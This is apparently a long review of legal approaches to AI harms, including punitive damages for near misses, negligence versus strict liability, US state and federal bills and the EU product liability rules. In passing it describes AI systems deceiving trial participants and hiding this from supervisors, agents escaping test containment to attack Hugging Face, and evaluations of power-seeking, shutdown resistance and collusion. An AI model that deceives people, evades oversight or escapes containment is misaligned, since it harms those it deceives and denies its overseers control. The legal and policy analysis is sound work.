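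Geistfeld objects that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off. Many people are already insured against injury, and strict liability would make developers buy overlapping cover and pass on the cost. If that cost exceeded the value of the extra safety, the public would lose. This objection is strongest for frequent, modest injuries and weaker for catastrophes, which people's own policies would not fully cover either.

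### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Economists see a use for punitive damages beyond punishing outrageous conduct. In 1998 A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that they should make up for the times an injurer escapes paying. If a company is held liable for only one in four of the injuries it causes, it should pay four times the harm in each of those cases, so that on average it bears the full cost.

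Companies that escape liability usually do so because victims do not sue or cannot identify who hurt them. Weil argues that a developer would also escape liability for a disaster that left nobody able to collect damages, so courts should award punitive damages against it when the same kind of conduct causes a smaller, compensable harm.

Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss that nobody could compensate. The expected loss is $10 million. Suppose also that conduct of this kind produces a compensable incident 1 time in 100. To make the developer expect to pay $10 million, a court has to award a hundred times as much when an incident occurs:

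($10 trillion × 1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/100) = $1 billion

This comes on top of compensation for the people the incident hurt.

Weil's formula divides the charge among claimants. It appears in a post for AI researchers, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (Cᴘ / Cᴛ) × (Eᴘ / Eᴀ)

S is the punitive award to one claimant. N is the expected harm too large to compensate, which is $10 million in the example. Cᴘ is the claimant's compensatory damages, and Cᴛ is all the compensable harm the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the claimant's injury is related to the larger danger, and equals 1 for an injury of average relevance.

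If the only possible incident would injure one person, at a cost of $5 million, then Cᴘ is $5 million. The incident had a 1-in-100 chance of happening, so Cᴛ is $50,000. The first fraction is therefore 100, and the award is again $1 billion.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

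These figures leave out the chance that the trial would go wrong so visibly. If only one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times larger to correct this. Weil's post has the same problem, because it suggests that juries can estimate Cᴛ from the harm the system has actually done.

Wrongful death law also limits damages. In almost every state, survivors can sue for what they lost, but nobody can recover the value that life had to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doubts that courts would apply the rule so literally but would prefer statutes that put a value on the lost life itself.

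### Which small harms count

Punitive damages of this kind make sense only if precautions against the claimant's harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Weil measures this by elasticity, the percentage fall in the catastrophic risk for each 1% fall in the claimant's expected harm. When precautions halve the claimant's expected harm, the elasticity is 1 if they also halve the catastrophic risk and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. In the formula, Eᴘ is the elasticity for the claimant's injury and Eᴀ is the average for all the compensable harms the system might cause.

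Suppose half of the expected compensable harm from the clinical trial system comes from deceiving patients and half from ordinary dosage mistakes. Precautions against deception have an elasticity of 0.9, because they also make the system less likely to deceive people about something more important. Precautions against dosage mistakes have an elasticity of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. If N is $10 million and Cᴛ is $1 million, a patient who suffers $100,000 of harm would receive $1.8 million in punitive damages if the harm came from deception and $200,000 if it came from a dosage mistake. The developer still pays the full $10 million on average, but it has a much stronger reason to prevent deception.

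A court would need technical evidence for these figures. To estimate N, Weil suggests testing whether the model is capable of following particular routes to catastrophe and, if it is, how likely it is to do so. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum, since the tests may miss others. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research could run these tests and also check whether the model seeks power, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems.

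Estimating the elasticities requires a different kind of experiment. Researchers would have to add the precautions that would have prevented the claimant's injury, then measure how much the model's dangerous behaviour falls in the catastrophic scenarios. Showing that the model no longer deceives trial participants would not be enough, because developers can often train away one symptom easily and leave the underlying problem in place.

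N should reflect what a reasonable developer would have known when it trained or released the system. The post says evaluators should not raise their estimates merely because an incident occurred, but Weil told AXRP that the way a system fails can still reveal what the developer should have known. A jury would have to use the incident as evidence of what the developer could have found out, without assuming that it had always been likely.

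The attack on Hugging Face fits the scheme fairly well, because tighter containment would have stopped the agents and would also make a more dangerous escape less likely. The visa applications do not fit, because they caused no compensable harm. However worrying the behaviour was, Cᴘ is zero, so the punitive award is also zero.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

State law generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which are even harder to prove than negligence. Weil would drop this requirement, because compensatory damages can be too low to deter a company regardless of its state of mind. But courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's theory, and Weil does not expect them to make such a large change. A state legislature could make this change by statute.

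The US Constitution limits punitive damages in every state. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the buyer of a new car discovered that it had been repainted before the sale. An Alabama jury awarded $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court held that the reduced award was still so excessive that it violated due process. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm, and what penalties the law sets for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

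The punitive awards in Weil's clinical trial example are 200 times the compensation, but Weil replies that some courts have allowed high multiples. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award where the actual damages were $19,000, and the main opinion considered the much greater harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused. Months after *State Farm*, a federal appeals court upheld awards of 37 times the compensation to two guests bitten by bedbugs in a motel. The appeals court noted that the motel had profited by hiding the problem and might otherwise escape punishment. Weil also argues that a statute would give companies fair notice of what they might have to pay, and fair notice is one of the Supreme Court's main concerns.

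A later decision, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), poses a more serious problem. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not parties to the case. It added that only potential harm to the claimant counts. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties. Fair notice does not remove that objection. Weil's paper suggests that a statute could send part of each award to an AI safety fund, but the developer would still be paying for a danger to people outside the case.

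Legislation has political obstacles too. Weil concedes that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always limit liability, but thinks lawmakers might be more receptive to expanding it if they were also considering a ban or a pause on AI development, because liability would look moderate by comparison.

### Juries and the risk of extinction

Experts disagree widely about the risk from AI, and the size of an award depends directly on whom the jury believes. In the $10 trillion example, a risk of one in a million leads to an award of $1 billion. An estimate of one in 10,000 would raise the award to $100 billion, and an estimate of one in a billion would reduce it to $1 million.

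Weil replies that the jury only has to estimate the risk from one system at the time of one decision, not the chance that AI in general will end humanity. Jurors already choose between rival experts and put figures on pain and suffering. Any policy that tries to reduce the risk also depends on some estimate of its size, and a jury makes its estimate after the system has failed, when more evidence is available.

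Weil also argues that juries do not need to be accurate, provided they are not biased. If some awards are too high and others too low, developers will still expect to pay roughly the right amount. This is true only if developers can pay the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $40 billion, the developer is worth $50 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $70 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer can pay at most $50 billion, so it expects to pay only $30 billion. Because people disagree so widely about the risk, juries could often award more than a developer can pay.

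The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed leaving juries less discretion. A set formula would increase punitive damages based on how many warning signs from a list were present in an incident, such as the AI improving itself. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and says that many of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still need to use judgment. But Weil would welcome a simpler formula based on quantities that juries could estimate more easily, and a legislature could require juries to use it.

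### Suppressed and missing warning shots

Developers who pay heavily for small incidents may learn to prevent those incidents without making their systems any less dangerous. Weil accepts that this could happen and considers it a reason to give elasticity great weight. A developer that trained its system only to stop deceiving trial participants would face fewer lawsuits from them, but the punitive award in each remaining case would rise.

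In the $10 trillion example, suppose a superficial fix makes incidents ten times rarer, at 1 in 1,000. The award rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay at $10 million and it saves only on compensation. This reply fails if the fix prevents compensable incidents altogether, because there is then no lawsuit in which to charge for the risk. It fails even before that point if the award exceeds what the developer can pay. A company worth $5 billion could pay only half of the $10 billion award, so the same fix would halve its expected punitive damages.

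Developers could also avoid looking for incidents. Anthropic seems to have discovered the visa applications only when it went back through its agents' logs, according to Kahn, and it told the government months after they happened. If the incident had caused a compensable injury, Weil's scheme could have made that discovery extremely expensive. The scheme would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep logs and report what they show.

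Some disasters may happen without warning shots. Weil responds that the scheme depends on what developers expect. If they think a compensable incident is likely to come before a catastrophe, they have a reason to be careful even if no such incident ever occurs. Weil also thinks many dangerous systems would fail visibly before they could do the most harm. A system might pursue only a short-term goal, so getting caught afterwards would not deter it. Or it might scam people for money as part of an attempt to take control and be shut down partway through.

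The number of expected warning shots limits how large a disaster the scheme can cover. If developers expect 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a loss up to 1,000 times the largest award they can pay. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies reached about $10 billion at most. With that as the maximum award, 1,000 warning shots would cover a $10 trillion catastrophe, but 10 would cover only $100 billion. Covering extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would take 8 million warning shots, or 80,000 under the much higher limit of $1 trillion that Weil's paper assumes. Smaller awards would still encourage some care, but they would fall far short of covering the full risk.

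Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer would have to assess the danger before a system was released. If there were good reason to expect few warning incidents before a catastrophe, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as US law does for new drugs.

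## The case for regulation before harm occurs

Weil would consider requiring government approval for AI models if a disaster seemed likely to come without warning. Other scholars think frontier AI needs rules, tests and outside checks regardless, because lawsuits come too late for the largest harms and the fear of being sued can make companies less safe. Most of them would also keep liability.

### When regulation works better than liability

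In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more about their own operations than regulators do. This is an argument for liability, because a company that expects to pay for accidents can use that knowledge to prevent them. Frontier AI developers also know far more about their models than any agency does. But nobody yet understands some of the largest dangers well, such as the chance that a model will evade human control, and governments know some things that developers don't, including classified details of weapons programmes.

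Liability gives a developer too little reason to avoid a harm that it could not pay for. This favours regulation, because a legal duty to run a test or install a safeguard is the same whatever the company is worth.

The case for regulation is also stronger when victims are unlikely to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company built it. When losses are small and spread across people in many places, the victims may not find it worth suing, and election interference may give nobody a legal claim.

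Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike. This advantage is small for frontier AI, because a regulator would have to inspect only the handful of companies that build the most capable models.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), showed why it generally makes sense to use both. Suppose a regulator cannot tell two developers apart, but an accident would cost $1 billion at one and $10 billion at the other. Basic testing costs $6 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. Thorough testing costs another $30 million a year and lowers the chance by one more point. Basic testing is worth its cost at both developers, but the additional testing is worth its cost only at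 the riskier one, where it prevents $100 million of expected harm a year.

Suppose also that only half of all accidents lead to a successful lawsuit, so each company expects to pay for half the harm it causes. Under liability alone, the riskier company tests thoroughly because this saves it $50 million in expected damages. The safer company does no testing because even basic tests would save it only $5 million. A single rule on its own would mean too little testing at one company or too much at the other. If the regulator requires basic testing and liability stays in place, both companies do the right amount of testing.

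This works only if the riskier company can pay. If it owned just $4 billion, thorough testing would save it only $20 million in expected damages, so it would stop at the basic tests. The regulator would then have to consider a stricter rule, even though that rule would be too strict for the safer company.

### Why negligence may suit AI better than its rivals

Ramakrishnan also argues for using both liability and regulation. Most of the 2026 article defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability, but it concludes that no form of liability is enough.

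One argument for negligence is that AI benefits people other than its developer. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft even if it had acted reasonably. And if a developer had to pay whenever someone used its model's information about medicine doses to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse questions about doses far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

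Weil proposes that governments subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised company would save money by having its model refuse each risky question. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would change that, and legislatures are unlikely to enact one.

Courts could instead limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts they could draw a clear line. A model that can attack power stations on its own would presumably count, but it is unclear whether one that finds flaws in complex software would. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, and courts already weigh risk in negligence cases.

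Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot deal with the decision to release a dangerous model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI model. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

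Product liability would not cover harm from stolen models or internal use, and it could confuse juries. In some design defect cases, California jurors have to consider whether a safer design was feasible. But nobody designs a model's weights, because training finds them by automated trial and error. If the underlying complaint is that the company tested too little, Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence case lets jurors consider the testing more directly.

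Negligence may also work better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth $5 billion whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm if the company takes no precautions. The company can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table add the cost of each programme to the expected loss that remains.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to the company under strict liability | Total cost to society |
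|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme because it can lose no more than its $5 billion. Under negligence, it can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company will choose it, because it costs $50 million and the basic one costs $60 million in total.

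The comprehensive programme is best for society, but even if courts insisted on it, the company would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says negligence liability gives the company a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programmes, but on these figures the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one. A regulator could require the comprehensive programme.

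### Two changes to negligence law

Ramakrishnan wants judges to widen the duty of care, because negligence law gives no remedy to a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent. Developers would then have to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. A general duty to avoid causing emotional distress would go too far. For example, it might have let some users sue OpenAI for the grief they felt when it withdrew its GPT-4o model.

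*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers a partial precedent. New York's highest court allowed victims of a fraud to sue the investment bank that employed the fraudster, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer has an even closer connection to an AI agent, because the developer made it.

The other change would make negligence easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family currently needs evidence of what the company did wrong, which can be expensive to find. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the chatbot's behaviour alone, as juries can already do for the kinds of accident that usually result from negligence. A stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

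This would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness. Many independent specialists used to work for the AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

### How lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for danger

A developer that finds a danger through testing creates evidence that claimants can use later. The results may show that the model could have caused the injury and that the company knew about the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid testing, as do makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods. US regulators can investigate those manufacturers, order recalls, or require tests and reports, but no regulator has comparable powers over frontier AI.

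The threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them. This matters more for AI because a few developers have most of the expertise and control access to the models, so few other people can find the dangers if they don't look. For this reason Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". This is an argument about incentives, and how much lawsuits actually reduce disclosure is an empirical question.

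Strict liability could strengthen a developer's incentive to publish a model's weights. When people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer's logs can help show that the model played a part in a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the weights instead, victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing can therefore reduce the developer's liability even though it increases the risk. Negligence law counters this incentive, because a jury could find that publishing the weights without a good reason was careless.

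A developer may also become more reckless after a disaster. If it expects a lawsuit to bankrupt it in a few years, it has little to lose by taking more risks. Ramakrishnan warns that it might try to build superhuman AI even faster, hoping to earn enough to survive.

Legislatures could try to correct these incentives by allowing extra damages against developers that failed to look for harms, or by making directors personally liable if they did not hire independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan thinks such ideas are worth exploring but unlikely to be enough. Developers should have a legal duty to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and officials or independent experts should have the power to check that they do so before harm occurs.

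In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. The 2026 article says they are now emerging. In June 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that liability should fill the gap until the United States had proper regulation, and support that regulation afterwards. They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. One reason is that liability's influence on a company depends on the company's own estimate of the danger, so the companies that most underestimate their models' risks may be the most eager to release them. A rule that applies to every developer, whatever the developer believes about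 its model, would counteract this.

Weil replied three months later that liability should be the main tool, with others filling the gaps. AI developers impose risks on other people, and the standard economic remedy is to make them bear the cost. A tax can do this for climate change, because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide even though nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular emission. With AI, by contrast, Weil thinks it is hard to put a price on a developer's conduct in advance but often possible to trace a harm to a particular system afterwards.

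The two sides partly agree. Weil accepts that courts may be too slow and wants legislatures to write the liability rules. To deal with overconfident companies, Weil proposes compulsory insurance. A developer could not release its model unless it bought a policy or raised enough capital to cover the risk. Weil admits that this requirement is partly regulation.

Weil also concedes that liability alone cannot solve the problem of companies moving abroad, and that it would work poorly if governments took over AI development. Some harms are too indirect for a lawsuit. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out an unsafe product, no court would hold Meta liable for the resulting harm. Weil therefore thinks some direct regulation of open models may be justified.

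To address harms too large to pay for, Weil would use punitive damages for near misses, while van der Merwe and colleagues favor requirements set in advance.

Researchers also disagree about strict liability. Weil favours it partly because it rewards companies for discovering new safety methods, whereas negligence would require only well-established ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues think negligence can also push companies beyond what regulations require, because courts consider industry standards as well as regulations. They left open the best mix of negligence and strict liability, but Ramakrishnan, one of those colleagues, has since rejected a general rule of strict liability for AI.

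Another disagreement concerns the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but limits their liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite it as an example of how legislatures can change liability rules. Weil thinks it would be a bad model for AI because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. On this view, AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

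### State laws and federal proposals

State law on frontier AI mainly requires disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

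California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Developers write their own safety plans and do not need the state's approval to release a model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties are similar, but developers have to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. As Ramakrishnan notes, both states require precautions against models acting on their own in ways that would be crimes if a human did the same.

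Federal proposals would go further, but none has become law. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws. By September 14, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

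Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would generally cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut their models down completely, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency shutdown order.

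The attack on Hugging Face shows why a power to block releases would not be enough. The models escaped during testing, before any decision to release them. A shutdown order could have stopped them only once OpenAI realised that the models were its own, which took days. Rules on how companies contain and monitor their tests would have addressed the problem more directly. Neither blocking releases nor ordering a shutdown could recover weights that a developer had already published.

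Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has presented a framework for addressing catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

The same is true of a bill that Anthropic proposed in October. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). California uses the same numbers. Any bill that Congress has not passed before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

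Officials may already be able to restrict some models under other laws. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the Commerce Department used export controls to limit access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

### Ignorance, capture and rigidity

Weil objects that government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it. Nobody can yet write rules that would guarantee the safety of a very capable model, short of a worldwide ban on building one. In Weil's view, regulation is good at spreading established safety practices but poor at making companies look for better ones.

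Supporters of regulation can reply that an agency does not need to know how to make AI safe before it requires companies to investigate the risks. Requiring companies to run tests, keep records and admit outside experts would help people learn more about those risks. This is a good argument for testing and disclosure rules but a weaker one for blocking releases, because officials would have to judge how dangerous a model is before it has failed.

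Regulatory capture is a particular concern because AI companies hold so much of the expertise that an agency may have to rely on them for information and staff. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that courts spread across many states may be harder to influence than a single agency. Ramakrishnan would therefore keep liability as a backstop even after Congress passes substantial regulation.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a compromise in which private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers that volunteered. In return, the developers would gain protection from tort liability when customers misused their models. This could bring in more expertise than an agency has, but certifiers competing for developers' business might be tempted to set easy standards. The liability protection would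 also weaken the backstop that Ramakrishnan wants to keep.

Rules can also become outdated or too strict. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that liability often adapts better to fast-changing technology than regulation does. Weil blames regulation for almost entirely stifling nuclear energy development in the United States, even though nuclear power is about as safe as wind and solar. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting a general duty of care, like the one in the Senate draft, and letting experts update the detailed standards.

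Keeping liability alongside regulation also gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require. Following regulations does not normally protect a company from a negligence claim if a reasonable company would have done more. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that giving developers immunity in return for compliance would weaken this incentive, and safety practices could stop improving.

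## The case for liability rules written by legislatures

Judges could keep developing liability rules for AI case by case, or a legislature could set them by statute before the first very large claim reaches court. In a statement to US senators, Arnold (2023) expected existing law to work well in some respects but warned that AI could lead to inconsistent results, penalties for the wrong parties and victims without compensation. Arnold saw an opportunity for Congress to act because courts can rule only on the facts of each case and may respond slowly.

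The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules, and the new ones apply to AI products from 9 December 2026. Members of Congress have written bills to expand AI liability and others to limit it, but Congress has passed none of them.

### What a statute can do that courts rarely do

A legislature can announce a liability rule before companies act. When a court changes the common law, it usually applies the new rule to the case in front of it, whose facts may be years old. Buick learned more than five years after Donald MacPherson's accident that it had owed him a duty of care. A developer needs to know its liability when it decides whether to release a model, and an insurer needs to know it when pricing the risk.

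A single statute can also replace rules that differ from state to state. Someone fired by an algorithm in Colorado has different legal options from someone in a state with no AI law, as The Fulcrum points out. Developers usually release the same model in every state, so the state with the strictest rule may set the standard for all of them. A federal statute would let Congress choose that standard deliberately.

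Some changes are unlikely to come from judges. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Judges occasionally shift the burden of proof to the defendant, but they do not set up compensation funds, promise immunity to companies that pass a test, or order whole industries to buy insurance.

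The history of workplace accidents shows why some liability rules have to come from legislatures. In 1900 an injured American worker normally had to prove that the employer had been careless, and could lose the case if a fellow worker was to blame. New York passed a law in 1910 that made employers in dangerous trades pay for injuries regardless of fault. The state's highest court struck it down on March 24, 1911. The next day a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York City killed 146 people. Voters amended the state constitution, the legislature passed a broader law, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1917. Under the new law, employers had to insure themselves and pay fixed amounts for injuries, and workers gave up the right to sue for more. A court could not have created this system, because it needed a payment schedule, compulsory insurance and a limit on lawsuits at the same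 time.

Statutes still leave a lot to judges. Most of the measures below depend on words such as "reasonable" or "defective", and companies will not know exactly what those words mean for an AI model until courts have applied them. Mistakes in a statute are also harder to correct than mistakes in a precedent, because a court can narrow a bad precedent in the next case, while a bad statute remains until a majority votes to change it.

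Not everyone accepts that AI needs new rules. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes the common claim that AI's unpredictability makes the legal requirements for causation impossible to meet. If Herbosch is right, a statute is less urgent. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can meet much of the need while Washington is in "complete political gridlock".

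### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853, which each member country must write into its own law, replaces the 1985 product liability directive. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules.

The new directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. This settles a question that US state courts have left open. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product caused the harm, even if it took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

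Older product liability rules mostly concern the state of a product on the day it was sold, which suits products that stay the same better than AI models that can change after sale. The new directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer that still controls the product is also liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to provide a necessary security update.

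Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the result. It is less clear how courts will treat an AI company that publishes a model's weights for free but profits indirectly, for instance by attracting customers to its paid services.

The directive's biggest help to claimants concerns proof. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

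- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use

A further presumption covers cases too complex to prove in the usual way. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, but shows that a defect or its causal link to the harm is likely, the court must presume it. The company can then try to disprove it.

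Suppose an AI product injures 100 people at a cost of $100,000 each. A defect caused 60 of the injuries, but only 20 of those 60 people can prove it. Under ordinary rules, the company pays $2 million for $6 million of harm. Now suppose the presumptions allow all 60 to recover, along with 10 people whose injuries had another cause that the company cannot establish. The company then pays $7 million, which is $1 million too much but much closer to the harm the defects caused, so it has a better reason to prevent defects.

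The directive compensates people, not companies, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes. A factory that wants to recover the cost of a ruined machine, or a shop that wants to recover lost sales, has to rely on each country's other liability rules.

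Companies can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was on the market or still under their control. This defence could be important for frontier AI, since developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. A developer that missed a defect because it did little testing could not rely on the defence, which depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than what the company knew. Member countries can exclude the defence in some circumstances.

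Under the new directive, claimants have three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The 1985 directive let countries cap a company's total liability for deaths and injuries from one type of defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive forbids caps. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. If all of them are insolvent, countries may pay victims from a compensation scheme, but they do not have to create one. The directive does not require companies to carry insurance.

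### Why the EU withdrew the AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, for claims based on fault rather than strict liability. It would have covered losses that the product liability rules leave out, provided national law recognised them, and both individuals and businesses could have used it. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. They would also have presumed a causal link between a company's carelessness and its system's output if the claimant showed that the company had broken a duty of care, that this had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the harm.

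The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the member governments and the European Parliament. The proposal had been stuck for more than two years. Industry groups argued that the revised product liability rules and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before harm occurs, were enough. The announcement came in the same week that US Vice President J.D. Vance attacked European AI rules at a summit in Paris, while the Commission was promising to reduce the burden of regulation. Axel Voss, the member of the Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that withdrawal would leave people with uncertain rules that differ between countries.

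Europe has therefore made it much easier to prove that an AI product was defective, but not that an AI company was careless. Businesses must still prove carelessness for most claims, and so must anyone who suffers a purely financial loss.

### American proposals to expand liability

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) is the closest American counterpart to the EU directive. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would treat AI systems as products and let claimants sue their developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had "exercised all possible care".

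The bill defines a product's design to include training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear, so a developer could not argue that a dangerous ability was outside the design because nobody had intended it. But a claimant who alleges a defective design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, a requirement Weil criticises in existing law. The bill waives this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term it does not define. Courts could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This inference would help claimants less than the European presumptions, because there may be no ordinary pattern to compare with the first accident of its kind.

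The bill covers more kinds of harm than the directive. It lists death, injury and property damage, but also financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. On its face, this would let people recover purely financial losses that negligence law usually excludes. However, the section on who may sue names attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. It does not clearly include companies, even though other parts of the bill refer to harm to businesses. This could matter a great deal if businesses suffered most of the losses in a disaster.

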